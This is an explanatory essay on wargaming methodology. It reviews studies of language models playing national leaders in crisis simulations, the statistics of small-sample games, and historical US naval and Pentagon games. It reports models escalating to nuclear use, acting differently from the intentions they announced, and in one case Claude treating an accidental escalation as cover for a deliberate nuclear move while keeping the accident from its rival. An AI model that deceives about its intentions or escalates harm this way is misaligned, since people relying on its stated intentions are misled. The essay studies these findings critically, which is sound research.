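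A gentler rule, under which each system only matches the other's last move, can also fail. If their sensors are perfect, the encounter stays at step 1. But if each system rates one move in ten a step too high and never rates one too low, the level rises by one step every ten replies on average and never falls. At three seconds a reply, the pair would need about 40 replies, or two minutes, to get from step 1 to step 5.

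Requiring an officer to approve anything above step 2 would stop both loops at that step, but it would also slow the frigate's defence against a real attack. A simulation can measure that trade-off by running thousands of accidental encounters and thousands of genuine attacks, then counting the fights started by mistake and the hits taken while waiting for approval. Since the rival's rule is usually secret, the organisers would have to try many plausible ones and look for a rule for their own ships that avoids escalation against most of them.

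Writers on military AI often compare this danger to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the US regulators' joint report, a large automated sell order hit an already volatile market, and high-speed trading programs passed the same futures contracts back and forth as prices fell. The comparison is apt in that the programs could do this without any of them malfunctioning. But the futures exchange handled every order, and an automatic five-second pause in trading helped to stop the fall. Exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. Two navies in a standoff have no equivalent body that can pause both sides' weapons or undo a missile strike.

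The combination of systems also matters when language models play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran the same alliance crisis with three pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash reached a threat to destroy cities in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a military base in the other's homeland. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each pair played this crisis only once, and a simulated president is very different from a ship's fire-control software. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have given a very misleading picture of its games with other models.

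### The first tests of language models as leaders

Concern about computers in crisis games is older than language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites 2021 research by Emery, which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery suggested that this was because computer models give too little weight to the non-material harms of war, and because players in an abstract, automated game don't feel how serious their decisions are.

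Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight invented nations, with copies of the same model playing all eight in each run. The nations interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. A separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models of the time, running each one ten times from a neutral start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack.

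They scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and it launched an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per run. No model's average fell significantly in any scenario. Claude 2 and the ordinary version of GPT-4 used no nuclear weapons in any scenario, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged about 20 strikes per run.

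The total score can mislead, because 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.78 with no violent actions. Llama-2-Chat scored only 4.44, although its nations averaged six violent actions per run and occasionally used nuclear weapons. The score also doesn't measure how nations interpreted each other's messages, so it can't show whether any of these conflicts resulted from a misunderstanding.

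Lamparth and colleagues tested whether language models behave like people by giving three OpenAI models the Taiwan Strait game that 48 teams of experts had played. In each game, a single model wrote the discussion of a whole six-person team and then chose the team's moves. Each configuration was run for 80 games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the human teams' rates. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o, so there is no sign that more capable models came closer to human choices. These figures may overstate how closely the models matched people, because a comparison with only 48 human teams could easily miss a moderate difference.

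In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon for targeting. The models also imitated people poorly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and their written discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". This makes them useless for studying how discussion leads a team into an error or how one stubborn member argues the team out of it.

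A military staff is more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it choose from a menu of options. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, report that the US Army and Marine Corps have already adopted language models to help with battle planning. They asked five models to write a recommendation for the president in a modified version of the same Taiwan crisis. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same question and compared all 190 possible pairs.

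The inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores in between, the researchers altered some texts. The average score was 0.08 when they swapped in synonyms, 0.17 when they reordered words or sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in content, and by that standard all five models gave inconsistent advice. GPT-4 was the least consistent in the opening crisis, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

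Inconsistent advice can still be good, since two good officers may also disagree, but the models' sensitivity to wording is more worrying. Shrivastava and colleagues removed the random element from the models' answers and rephrased the question without changing its meaning. For most models, the rephrasing could change the advice more than the random element had. Two officers who describe the same radar track in slightly different words might therefore bring their commander conflicting recommendations without knowing that the wording caused the conflict.

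### Why do the models escalate?

Payne's tournament used more recent models and recorded much more of their reasoning. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options. The models saw the options as descriptions, and the researcher ranked them from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions.

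GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation score was 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline, which falls between a threat against cities and a final warning. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. He hypothesizes that training on human ratings made the model tend toward restraint, and that strong enough pressure could overcome this tendency.

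Panda and Reddie look for an explanation in an earlier stage of training. They argue that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less of it explains how to end a war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely appear in print. The text a model learns from therefore contains far more reasons to escalate than to stop. Rivera and colleagues offered a similar explanation two years earlier and said it still needed testing.

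The game itself may cause the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the models' objectives matter more than their disposition. In their simulated border crisis, described in War on the Rocks, giving Red an explicit objective led to war, while giving it new tactical nuclear weapons did not. They played few games, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's picked from a menu. They say they don't know which difference from Payne's games mattered.

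Payne's rules give their suggestion some support. The side that escalates further gains ground, and a big enough lead wins the game. In one briefing, leaders read that they will lose their allies if they back down, and in another that whoever strikes first will probably survive. A concession therefore moves a player towards defeat, so the absence of concessions is not very surprising. Lamparth and colleagues found a related effect when they added the president's priorities to the briefing. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to put the AI weapon on full automatic, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

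But objectives can't explain everything. In Payne's alliance crisis, every pair had the same rules and briefing, but the two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed far below the other pairs. Differences between the models must matter too, whether they come from the text the models learned from or later training.

Instructions can also change how much language models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's wargame design substantially reduced escalation. The models' tendency to escalate is evidently not fixed, although the success of these changes does not show what causes it.

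In the other study, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries in November 2025. In the scenario, which Wolfe (2026) describes in *Playing the Adversary*, a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. The instructions included a penalty for escalation. The model kept up the pressure with armed coastguard vessels, an export ban and staged media footage, but it stopped short of open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Russia specialists who reviewed the game thought real Russian leaders would have been more volatile.

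Wolfe attributes this caution partly to the penalty and partly to training text, which she thinks makes models more likely to give rational, consensus-style answers. Panda and Reddie think the text makes models more likely to escalate. Because training text is being used to explain both restraint and aggression, that explanation needs a more precise test than either game provides.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give players an explicit goal in half the runs and no goal in the other half, and within each half let some players write their own moves while others choose from a menu. Running every combination 50 times with each of three models would take 600 games. League and Dawson say AI players can get through hundreds of games in hours, whereas human players need months for a few dozen. To test the training-text explanation, researchers would also have to train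 copies of one model on different collections of writing about war and compare how they play.

### Choosing which crises people should play

That speed could make language models useful even to researchers who care only about human behaviour. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues for testing strategic ideas across large sets of scenarios, to expose hidden assumptions and fragile balances before a real crisis does. Panda and Reddie have doubts about AI players, but they would use models to look for contradictions in a scenario and to prepare answers to the questions players are likely to ask. Players who notice a contradiction may start disputing the scenario instead of playing it.

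The four factors suggested earlier for the frigate encounter produce 16 possible games, too many for 24 groups of officers. AI players could try all 16 first. Shrivastava's result on wording suggests writing each briefing in about five ways, because otherwise a difference between two scenarios might come from their phrasing. Ten runs of each wording would make 800 games.

The organisers could then have officers play the two versions in which the AI players misread the withdrawal most often, one in which they rarely did, and one chosen at random. The last two check the method. If officers misread the version that the AI players rarely misread just as often as the first two, the models' ranking is no use for choosing scenarios. If officers misread the random version most often, the models have missed a problem, and relying on their ranking would have kept that version out of the programme.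 There is a real chance of this, given that GPT-4o matched the human teams on fewer than half of the actions in the Taiwan game.

### Do the models misread each other?

Nuclear use does not measure misreading, because a model that understands its rival perfectly may still launch a missile. Payne's design comes closer to measuring it by separating what a model signals from what it does. On every turn, each model announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ. Actions matched signals 75 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2, 72 per cent for Claude and 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude reliably did what it announced at low levels of escalation, but when choosing among nuclear options, it went further than it had announced in most of its actions.

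The overall match rates are generous because an action counts as a match if its value is within 50 points of the signal's. A formal diplomatic protest has a value of 3 and a border incursion 50, so a leader who announced a protest and then sent troops across the border would count as matching his signal. Most crises at sea and in the air involve acts between these two in severity, so the measure cannot detect mismatches in the range where detecting them would be most useful.

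The timing of the signals is a bigger problem. In one part of the appendix, Payne describes them as a way to communicate within a turn, but in the account of the decision process, neither side sees the other's signal until the next turn, when it can also see the other's action. If the game worked this way, a side received a promise of restraint only when it could already see whether the sender had kept it, so the promise came too late to reassure.

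Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") could still influence later turns. Payne counted 285 of them, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 27 per cent of cases. In the other cases, the opponent may have misunderstood the threat, disbelieved it, or believed it and carried on anyway. Only the first would be a misreading, and the count does not show how often it happened.

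The models also forecast each other's moves. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its rivals showed. A wrong forecast doesn't prove that a model misread a signal, because the rival might have sent a clear message and then done something else.

The best evidence on misreading comes from the tournament's accidents. When a model chose any nuclear option, from signalling upwards, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, depending on the risk of miscalculation the model had reported. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. There were 46 accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games, and two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents.

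No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested that they consider doing so. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet; Claude, for example, reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Their rivals attributed the accidents to the other side's character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as having a "consistent escalation bias" and unreliable signals. Payne compares this to the familiar human error of explaining others' behaviour by their personality and overlooking their circumstances.

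These quotations show that the error occurs, but not how often. It would help to know how many of the 46 accidents the rivals took for deliberate acts, and how many deliberate acts they took for accidents. Payne's own analysis illustrates how easy the two are to confuse. He presents GPT-5.2's final move in one game as a surprise strike by a model that had built a reputation for not following through. But the model had signalled an expanded nuclear campaign (725) and chose exactly that. An accident then turned the choice into all-out war (1,000).

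If the tournament's totals treat accidents in the same way, they overstate deception. The published rates imply that roughly 105 actions went well beyond the signal, and the 46 accidents could account for a large share of them. Recording the chosen action and the resulting action in separate columns would show which of these were accidents.

A small change would turn the accident rule into a proper experiment. After every unexpectedly severe move, the organisers would ask the other side how likely it was that the move was an accident. In half the games, the side that had the accident would also have to send an explanation before the next turn. Some deliberate attacks would need to come with the same explanation. Officers could play the same game, which would show whether people make the same mistake as the models and whether an explanation helps them more.

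In the NATO game, the attachés complained that they could not work out what Russia, played by a language model, wanted, so they struggled to plan a response. Wolfe blames the instructions. They asked the model for a short rationale, and it mostly described what a move achieved instead of why it chose that move over the alternatives. Nobody gave it a clear final objective either. At one point it proposed an Arctic environmental conference under the United Nations, apparently for the sake of completeness. An attaché who searched that proposal for a hidden Russian purpose would have been like the frigate's captain, looking for a motive behind a turn caused by a broken antenna.

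Communication from NATO to the model may also have failed. Participants felt that the model kept up the pressure whatever NATO did, as if its course were fixed in advance. That fits RAND's forecast that machines will struggle with signals of restraint. But the model may equally have identified the restraint and continued because its instructions favoured steady pressure. Asking the model "What is NATO trying to tell you?" after each NATO move would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to check the answers against the model's later moves, since a model can describe a signal correctly and still not take it into account when it acts.

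## How far can a finding from a few games be trusted?

Findings about human players usually rest on a few dozen plays or fewer, so they may be due to chance. More plays reduce that risk but do not correct a fault in the game's design.

### What 24 plays can show

In the invented exercise with 24 plays, leaders misread 9 of the 18 withdrawals that reached them correctly. A second exercise with similar players might easily have produced 6 or 12. Organisers can express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval. If they repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the underlying rate, which is the rate they would find if an unlimited number of groups played the same game.

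For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of signals and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For the leaders, p is 0.5 and n is 18, so the interval is 0.5 ± 0.21.

| Link | Signals misread | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 of 24 | 12.5% | 4% to 31% |
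| Operators | 3 of 21 | 14.3% | 5% to 35% |
| Leaders | 9 of 18 | 50% | 29% to 71% |

The organisers can say that leaders often misread the withdrawal, since even 29 per cent is a lot, but not whether the software or the operators did worse. The leaders' link looks worse than the operators'. If the two rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear in only 3 or 4 per cent of exercises (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). But the organisers chose this comparison after seeing which link had failed most, so that figure makes the finding look slightly stronger than it is.

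The follow-up with a crewed aircraft has the same problem. If leaders misread 2 of 18 crewed withdrawals, the contrast with 9 of 18 uncrewed ones is fairly convincing. If they misread 5, a gap that large would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time, and the organisers still wouldn't know whether the missing pilot mattered. To estimate how often leaders misread a signal to within 10 percentage points, the organisers would need about 92 correct signals to reach the leaders. That would take about 123 plays, because a quarter of the signals fail earlier.

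Rare accidents are harder to study. If no frigate fires by mistake in 24 plays, the true rate of such accidents could still be as high as about 12 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 0.88²⁴, or about 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of plays gives a quick estimate of this limit. Showing that an accident happens in fewer than one play in a hundred would take about 300 plays without one.

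### Why five signals in one play are not five plays

Putting five signals in each play gives 120 observations from 24 plays. But a captain who decides early that the rival is bluffing will probably interpret the remaining signals based on that belief, so her later answers add less information than a new captain's would.

The design effect measures how much information is lost because interpretations in the same play are correlated. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of signals per play and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 if the interpretations are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With five signals and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 120 observations give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

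Adding plays helps more than adding signals to each play. Ten signals in each of 24 plays would give 240 observations, worth about 65 independent signals. Five signals in each of 48 plays would also give 240 observations, but they would be worth about 109. With 24 plays, the total can never be worth more than 80 independent signals, however many signals each play includes. These figures assume a correlation of 0.3 between signals in the same play, and organisers would have to estimate the real value from their logs.

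People who discuss a crisis together, as the players in each CSIS room did, influence each other. Schechter and colleagues therefore warn analysts to group individual survey answers by team before using them to explain what a team decided.

### Biases that more plays do not remove

Suppose captains at sea would misread 30 per cent of withdrawals, but something about the game raises the rate to 50 per cent. With 18 signals, the interval would run from 29 to 71 per cent, which just includes the true rate. With 1,800 signals, it would run from 48 to 52 per cent and exclude the true rate. The larger exercise would be more misleading because it would give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The same happens when researchers run one biased language model a thousand times.

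*Players who represent a foreign government.* An American officer playing a Chinese admiral may give an American's idea of a Chinese decision. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of the Pentagon's wargaming by Congress's audit office, reports that several organisations said they struggled to find qualified people to play the adversary. Intelligence analysts usually play this role, and the organisers of many games compete for them. Some wargaming guides recommend officers with operational experience instead, because analysts may not know how to write a realistic military plan. Organisers could run the same scenario with both. If the analysts read a withdrawal as a trick and the officers read it as restraint, the finding depends on who plays the adversary.

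War on the Rocks has warned that wargame players are too inclined to act. Organisers could measure this by including a few plays in which the rival only carries out routine patrols. If a third of captains still report hostile intent, some of the hostility they report in the main scenario probably comes from expecting a wargame to contain a crisis.

*Adjudication.* Umpires can be wrong as well as biased. An official told GAO that one research centre did not know about certain underwater capabilities and so could not properly judge the players' moves. Tecott says adjudicators sometimes guess roughly at the outcome of fighting, and she suggests that they use analysts' models of military campaigns. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, object that umpires help to drive a crisis they are not part of, so the result reflects the umpires' choices as well as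 the players'.

*Sponsors' interests.* One US military command suspected that an aerospace company was using a wargame to promote systems it sold. Officials told GAO that contractors have a financial reason to please sponsors, and that military staffs may avoid results that embarrass their superiors. Some organisations have protection against this pressure. Federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity, and staff at the Naval War College do not work under the commanders who sponsor their games.

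The stakes in a wargame are low because nobody dies if a player guesses wrong, but players may still take the game seriously. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) compared a virtual wargame with a survey using the same scenario. In the wargame, 97.5 per cent of players answered comprehension questions correctly, against 73 per cent of survey respondents. This is good evidence that players pay attention, but an attentive player may still be much less frightened than a real minister.

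Results can also depend on the research method. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares surveys with SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame that Goldblum and Reddie helped to build. In the surveys, giving a country "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield ones, made escalation more likely, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. Neither result shows what real leaders would do, but an effect that weakens when people play out the scenario deserves more caution than one that is similar in both methods.

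The difference between two versions of a game can be more trustworthy than the rate in either version. If the urge to act makes every captain 10 percentage points more likely to fire, the difference between the crewed and uncrewed versions stays the same. But some biases affect one version more than the other. Firing on a crewed boat would kill people, but the deaths in a game are imaginary, so the low stakes may weaken players' restraint more in the crewed version. The game would then understate how much a crew's presence affects the decision to fire.

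### When the script makes the accident happen

The misfire in the Hoover Institution's Taiwan Strait game was scripted, so the game can show how teams respond to such an accident but not how often misfires happen.

The risk of escalation from a misfire is the chance of a misfire multiplied by the chance that people escalate after one. Suppose 30 per cent of teams escalate after a misfire. If the weapon misfires in one crisis in ten, about 3 crises in 100 will escalate because of a misfire. If it misfires in one crisis in a thousand, about 3 in 10,000 will. The game can estimate only the 30 per cent. The misfire rate has to come from tests of the weapon or records of its use.

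Even the 30 per cent may not apply to real misfires. A scripted accident can come at a convenient moment, when both teams have had time to read their briefings. At sea, a classifier is more likely to fail when the strait is crowded and the contacts are unfamiliar, which is also when tired crews are least able to work out what went wrong. Organisers could schedule the misfire at a calm moment in some plays and a chaotic one in others. They could also leave it out of some plays, so that players who have heard about the game do not wait for it.

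### What more than a hundred plays can show

The International Crisis Wargame is one of the few crisis games that researchers have repeated often enough to compare groups properly. Schneider and colleagues ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, online and at ten physical locations, including several American universities and sites in Norway, Argentina and Thailand.

The game concerns cyberattacks on the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. Each team of four to six people acts as the cabinet of "Our State", which is in a dispute over a neighboring region with "Other State", an equally powerful nuclear rival on the region's other side. In the first scenario, Other State takes over the region. In the second, it invades Our State and prepares its nuclear forces.

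The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that Other State had such a weapon against them. Others were in both situations, and the rest were in neither. After each scenario, the team wrote a response plan and chose from a list of 16 actions, and its members completed individual surveys.

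None of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.6 per cent, a much tighter limit than 24 plays could give. In the second scenario, no team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, but 21 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon did, as did 11 per cent of teams with both the cyber weapon and the vulnerability.

If the teams split evenly, each condition had about 28, and the percentages correspond to roughly six teams and three, a gap that could easily be chance. But there were nine nuclear attacks among about 56 teams with the cyber weapon and none among a similar number without it. If the weapon made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The first scenario's nuclear alerts are much weaker evidence. About 40 per cent of teams with the cyber weapon put their forces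 on alert, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in five.

In the first scenario, 60 per cent of players whose team had the vulnerability but not the cyber weapon said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. This contradicts a common prediction that a government will strike first if it fears losing control of its nuclear weapons. Teams that were confident in their own cyber weapon were more dangerous. The briefings described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost identical, equally uncertain language, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. Some planned to repair the vulnerability, although their briefing said it was unclear how.

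Schneider and colleagues had not expected this difference. They could see it because the wording stayed the same while the side that benefited changed. If they had run only one game, they might have attributed a team's faith in its cyber weapon to one persuasive minister.

Some teams responded to the vulnerability by handing launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automated systems. As a deterrent, one team ordered its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the control system, and planned to tell Other State about the order. Nobody played Other State, so the game could not show whether a rival would have seen the order as a deterrent or as preparation for an attack.

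That gap is a result of designing the game to be repeated so often. A live opponent would have made each crisis different, and umpires would have brought their own judgments, so the researchers left out both and gave each team only one move per scenario. Facilitators followed a script and could not answer questions beyond it. The game provides good evidence about how teams respond to the same situation, but it can't measure how often signals are misread, because no signal reaches anyone who could misread it.

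The cyber weapon also worked better than a real one probably would. The researchers deliberately described a worst case, and they say such a weapon is unlikely unless a country has built a highly centralised control system with little backup. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams that had only the cyber weapon used it. This shows how tempting such a weapon would be, but doesn't estimate how likely a government is to have one.

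The players were varied, but 71 per cent were American. The briefing booklets mentioned a port in the disputed region, though the presenters did not emphasise it. American players in particular seized on the port because they struggled to understand why a state would fight over a semi-autonomous region with no strategic asset. More games with American teams would probably have produced the same response. Expertise seems to have mattered less. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, Schneider says cyber and nuclear experts played the crises very similarly, although cyber experts gave more detailed instructions for using cyber weapons.

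Repeated plays by one research team also all use that team's design. Goldblum and Reddie want experimental games to be reproducible, so that a different research team can run the same experiment and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. The Hoover Institution has published the materials needed to do this with the International Crisis Wargame. To study misreading, the game would also need a second team of players to play Other State and interpret the first team's plan, the same change that the Taiwan Strait game needs.

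### Why the Pentagon has trouble comparing its games

Few of the Pentagon's own games meet this standard, and officials do not claim they do. They told GAO that a single wargame should not justify any major decision and that wargames do not predict the future. They prefer to run games in a series and combine them with live exercises, computer models and other research. Gordon reports in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at CNAS, agrees and adds that two participants can leave the same game with different lessons.

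Analysts can combine results from several games only if they can find the earlier ones. The Pentagon set up a central repository in 2015, but most organisations did not have to contribute to it. Some officials found it hard to use, and several wargaming officials did not know it existed. The Army, the Navy and other organisations kept results in separate systems with no regular way of sharing them. An analyst who wanted to know whether ten games about uncrewed vessels had produced the same misreading might find only two or three reports. If sponsors are more likely to circulate dramatic or convenient results, those reports will also be a biased sample.

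GAO made ten recommendations, and the Department of Defense agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed three as implemented, all concerning training and qualifications for wargaming staff. The Navy, for example, has set requirements for game directors, developers and analysts and introduced a two-week course. The other seven remain open, including those on sharing wargame data across the department, keeping a master calendar of games and assessing the risks of relying on outside companies. As of December 2025, the department had given GAO no update on these three open recommendations.

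Better training may reduce mistakes in individual games. But without shared records, designers can still repeat a fault that another organisation found years earlier, and nobody can calculate a misreading rate across games whose logs are missing.

### What one game can establish

Peter Perla, Robert Rubel and other experienced wargamers value a single game because players can do something that nobody on the planning staff had considered, as the opposing commander did in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US exercise. A statistical experiment can test such a move only after somebody has thought of it.

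This is a good defence of exploratory games, and Goldblum and Reddie also accept that one game can be used to explore a problem. They object when people treat the outcome as typical or claim to know what caused it. Suppose one captain, in one play, takes a vessel's lost data link for a diplomatic concession. That is enough to disprove the claim that no competent captain would make this mistake, provided the log shows what she believed at the time. Other claims need more evidence:

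| Claim | Is one play enough? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A captain can mistake a lost link for a concession | Yes, within the game | A check that real vessels behave as the game's vessel did |
| Captains often make this mistake | No | Many plays with different captains |
| They make it because the vessel is uncrewed | No | Random assignment to crewed and uncrewed versions |
| They would make it as often at sea | No | Trials with real crews, or records of real encounters |

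The check on the vessel's behaviour matters because a surprising result can come from a flaw in the game's rules. If players discover that the scoring doesn't penalise ramming, they may ram other ships for that reason alone. If the vessel in the game turns sharply whenever it loses its link, but the real one slows down and stops, the captain's mistake may never happen at sea.

Finding no surprises in a game is much weaker evidence than finding one. If captains make a particular mistake in 10 per cent of plays, a single play has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while 24 plays have a 92 per cent chance of revealing it at least once. Repeating a game therefore helps with exploration too, though the organisers have less reason to keep every play the same. They may discover more by changing the players, the weather and the rival's behaviour each time, although they then won't be able to calculate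 a rate from the results.

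## What have wargames predicted, and what have they missed?

Repeating a game can show that players reliably make a mistake, but only real events can show whether people make it outside the game. Three famous sets of American games can be partly checked against later events: the Navy's games before the Second World War, the Pentagon's on Vietnam, and a huge exercise in 2002. Their records are mixed, though people often cite all three as prophecies.

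### What counts as a prediction

A claim counts as a prediction only if someone writes it down before the event and the event could prove it wrong. For example, "If this vessel loses its data link near a foreign frigate, the frigate's captain will report an attack" would be wrong if the link failed there and the captain reported no attack. "Uncrewed vessels could cause misunderstandings" doesn't qualify, because no event could disprove it.

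The second statement is conditional, like most findings from games, so nobody can check it until a vessel loses its link near a frigate. If a navy acts on the warning by fitting a lamp that signals a lost link, nobody will ever learn whether the forecast was right.

Counting only the successes doesn't show whether wargames help with prediction either. Suppose a team games 50 encounters, forecasts each time that the captain will hold fire, and is right 45 times. Anyone could have matched that record without playing a game by making the same forecast every time. A fair record includes the misses and compares the game's forecasts with those from a cheaper method, such as asking an expert.

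### The Naval War College and the war with Japan

In 1960 Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II, spoke to student officers at the Naval War College. According to a Hoover Institution essay, he told them that people had fought the war so often in the college's game rooms that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". In the version that the historian Craig Symonds gives in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, Nimitz made one exception, for Japan's kamikaze pilots.

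Either way, this is a graduate's recollection 15 years after a victory. The college's files are better evidence because they contain the rules and accounts written at the time. Friedman (2018) uses them in *Winning a Future War* to argue that gaming made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the navy's transformation between the wars.

The games had many features that an exercise on misreading needs. Students played both sides, commanders whose forces could not see each other sat in separate rooms, and messages took time to send and decode. Friedman credits the games with several accurate warnings. Players learned that a Pacific war would use up aircraft at a very high rate, and the navy stepped up pilot training as war approached. They also learned that bombs would often disable a carrier's flight deck, so the navy looked for decks that crews could repair quickly. Without such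 decks, he says, the United States would have had no working carriers in the Pacific during vital periods of 1942 and 1943.

The best example is a game played in 1933, which Friedman describes in the Hoover Institution's recorded discussion *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026). The war plan at the time sent the American fleet straight across the Pacific to the Philippines. The American side won the game, as it usually did, but most of its battleships were damaged below the waterline. They had no dry dock within reach and would have sunk at anchor while the Japanese ships went home for repairs. The college's evaluator sent this conclusion to the chief of naval operations, who replaced the plan with a step-by-step advance.

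That warning was written and specific, and the navy acted on it, so nobody can prove that the old plan would have failed. Friedman instead compares the navy with its Japanese and British counterparts, which also had excellent officers but never thought through a long Pacific campaign. The comparison is suggestive, but the United States also had far more industry than Japan, which made a long campaign easier to contemplate.

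The most instructive error was American officers' assumption that Japan would train replacement pilots as they did. The players correctly foresaw heavy aircraft losses on both sides, but Japan trained only a few replacement pilots until 1944. In June of that year, in the Battle of the Philippine Sea, American fighters destroyed the Japanese strike force, but six of the nine Japanese carriers escaped. American commanders thought these carriers were still dangerous. At Leyte Gulf four months later, the Japanese used four of them as bait. Admiral William Halsey went north after them, leaving the American invasion shipping exposed to a powerful Japanese surface fleet.

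Halsey could see the Japanese carriers, but he did not know that they had almost no trained pilots left. Friedman traces the kamikaze surprise to the same false assumption, that a serious navy would not let itself run out of experienced pilots. No one at the Naval War College had imagined this happening, though a navy in that position had little chance of success with ordinary tactics. Friedman writes that the college tended to treat enemies as Americans who spoke other languages. Its games were also a poor guide to what would make Japan surrender.

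Another large gap was submarine attacks on trade. American submarines sank almost 5 million tons of Japanese shipping, but the games included only small-scale attacks. Friedman thinks these were small because the players expected powerful neutral countries, above all the British Empire, to be watching.

Nimitz's claim is also easier to support because the college played so many games. According to *America Adapting*, it played 136 strategic and operational wargames between the wars, 127 of them against Japan. If each of those 127 had only a 2 per cent chance of containing something that resembled a particular wartime event, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98¹²⁷, or about 92 per cent. An officer could therefore find a precedent for almost any event after the war, even though nobody in 1935 would have known which game to believe.

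Some results were wrong, and these are rarely quoted. Under the Naval War College's rules, lightly armed scout planes sometimes wrecked the flight decks of carriers protected by fighters. Friedman says in the Hoover discussion that William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, gave British guns more power than they had, then used the results to argue that the United States had got a bad deal in the Washington Naval Treaty.

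The college soon lost its direct influence. In 1934 the navy moved it from the office of the chief of naval operations into the education system, and, according to Hoover Institution material by Friedman, stopped asking for its views on new warships. The college had more influence through its graduates, who included all but one of the navy's admirals when the United States entered the war.

### The Sigma games and Vietnam

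The Pentagon's Sigma games are a closer test, because the United States later did much of what the players had tried. The Joint Staff ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967. The first of the two 1964 games lasted from 6 to 9 April and had three teams of about 15 players, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*.

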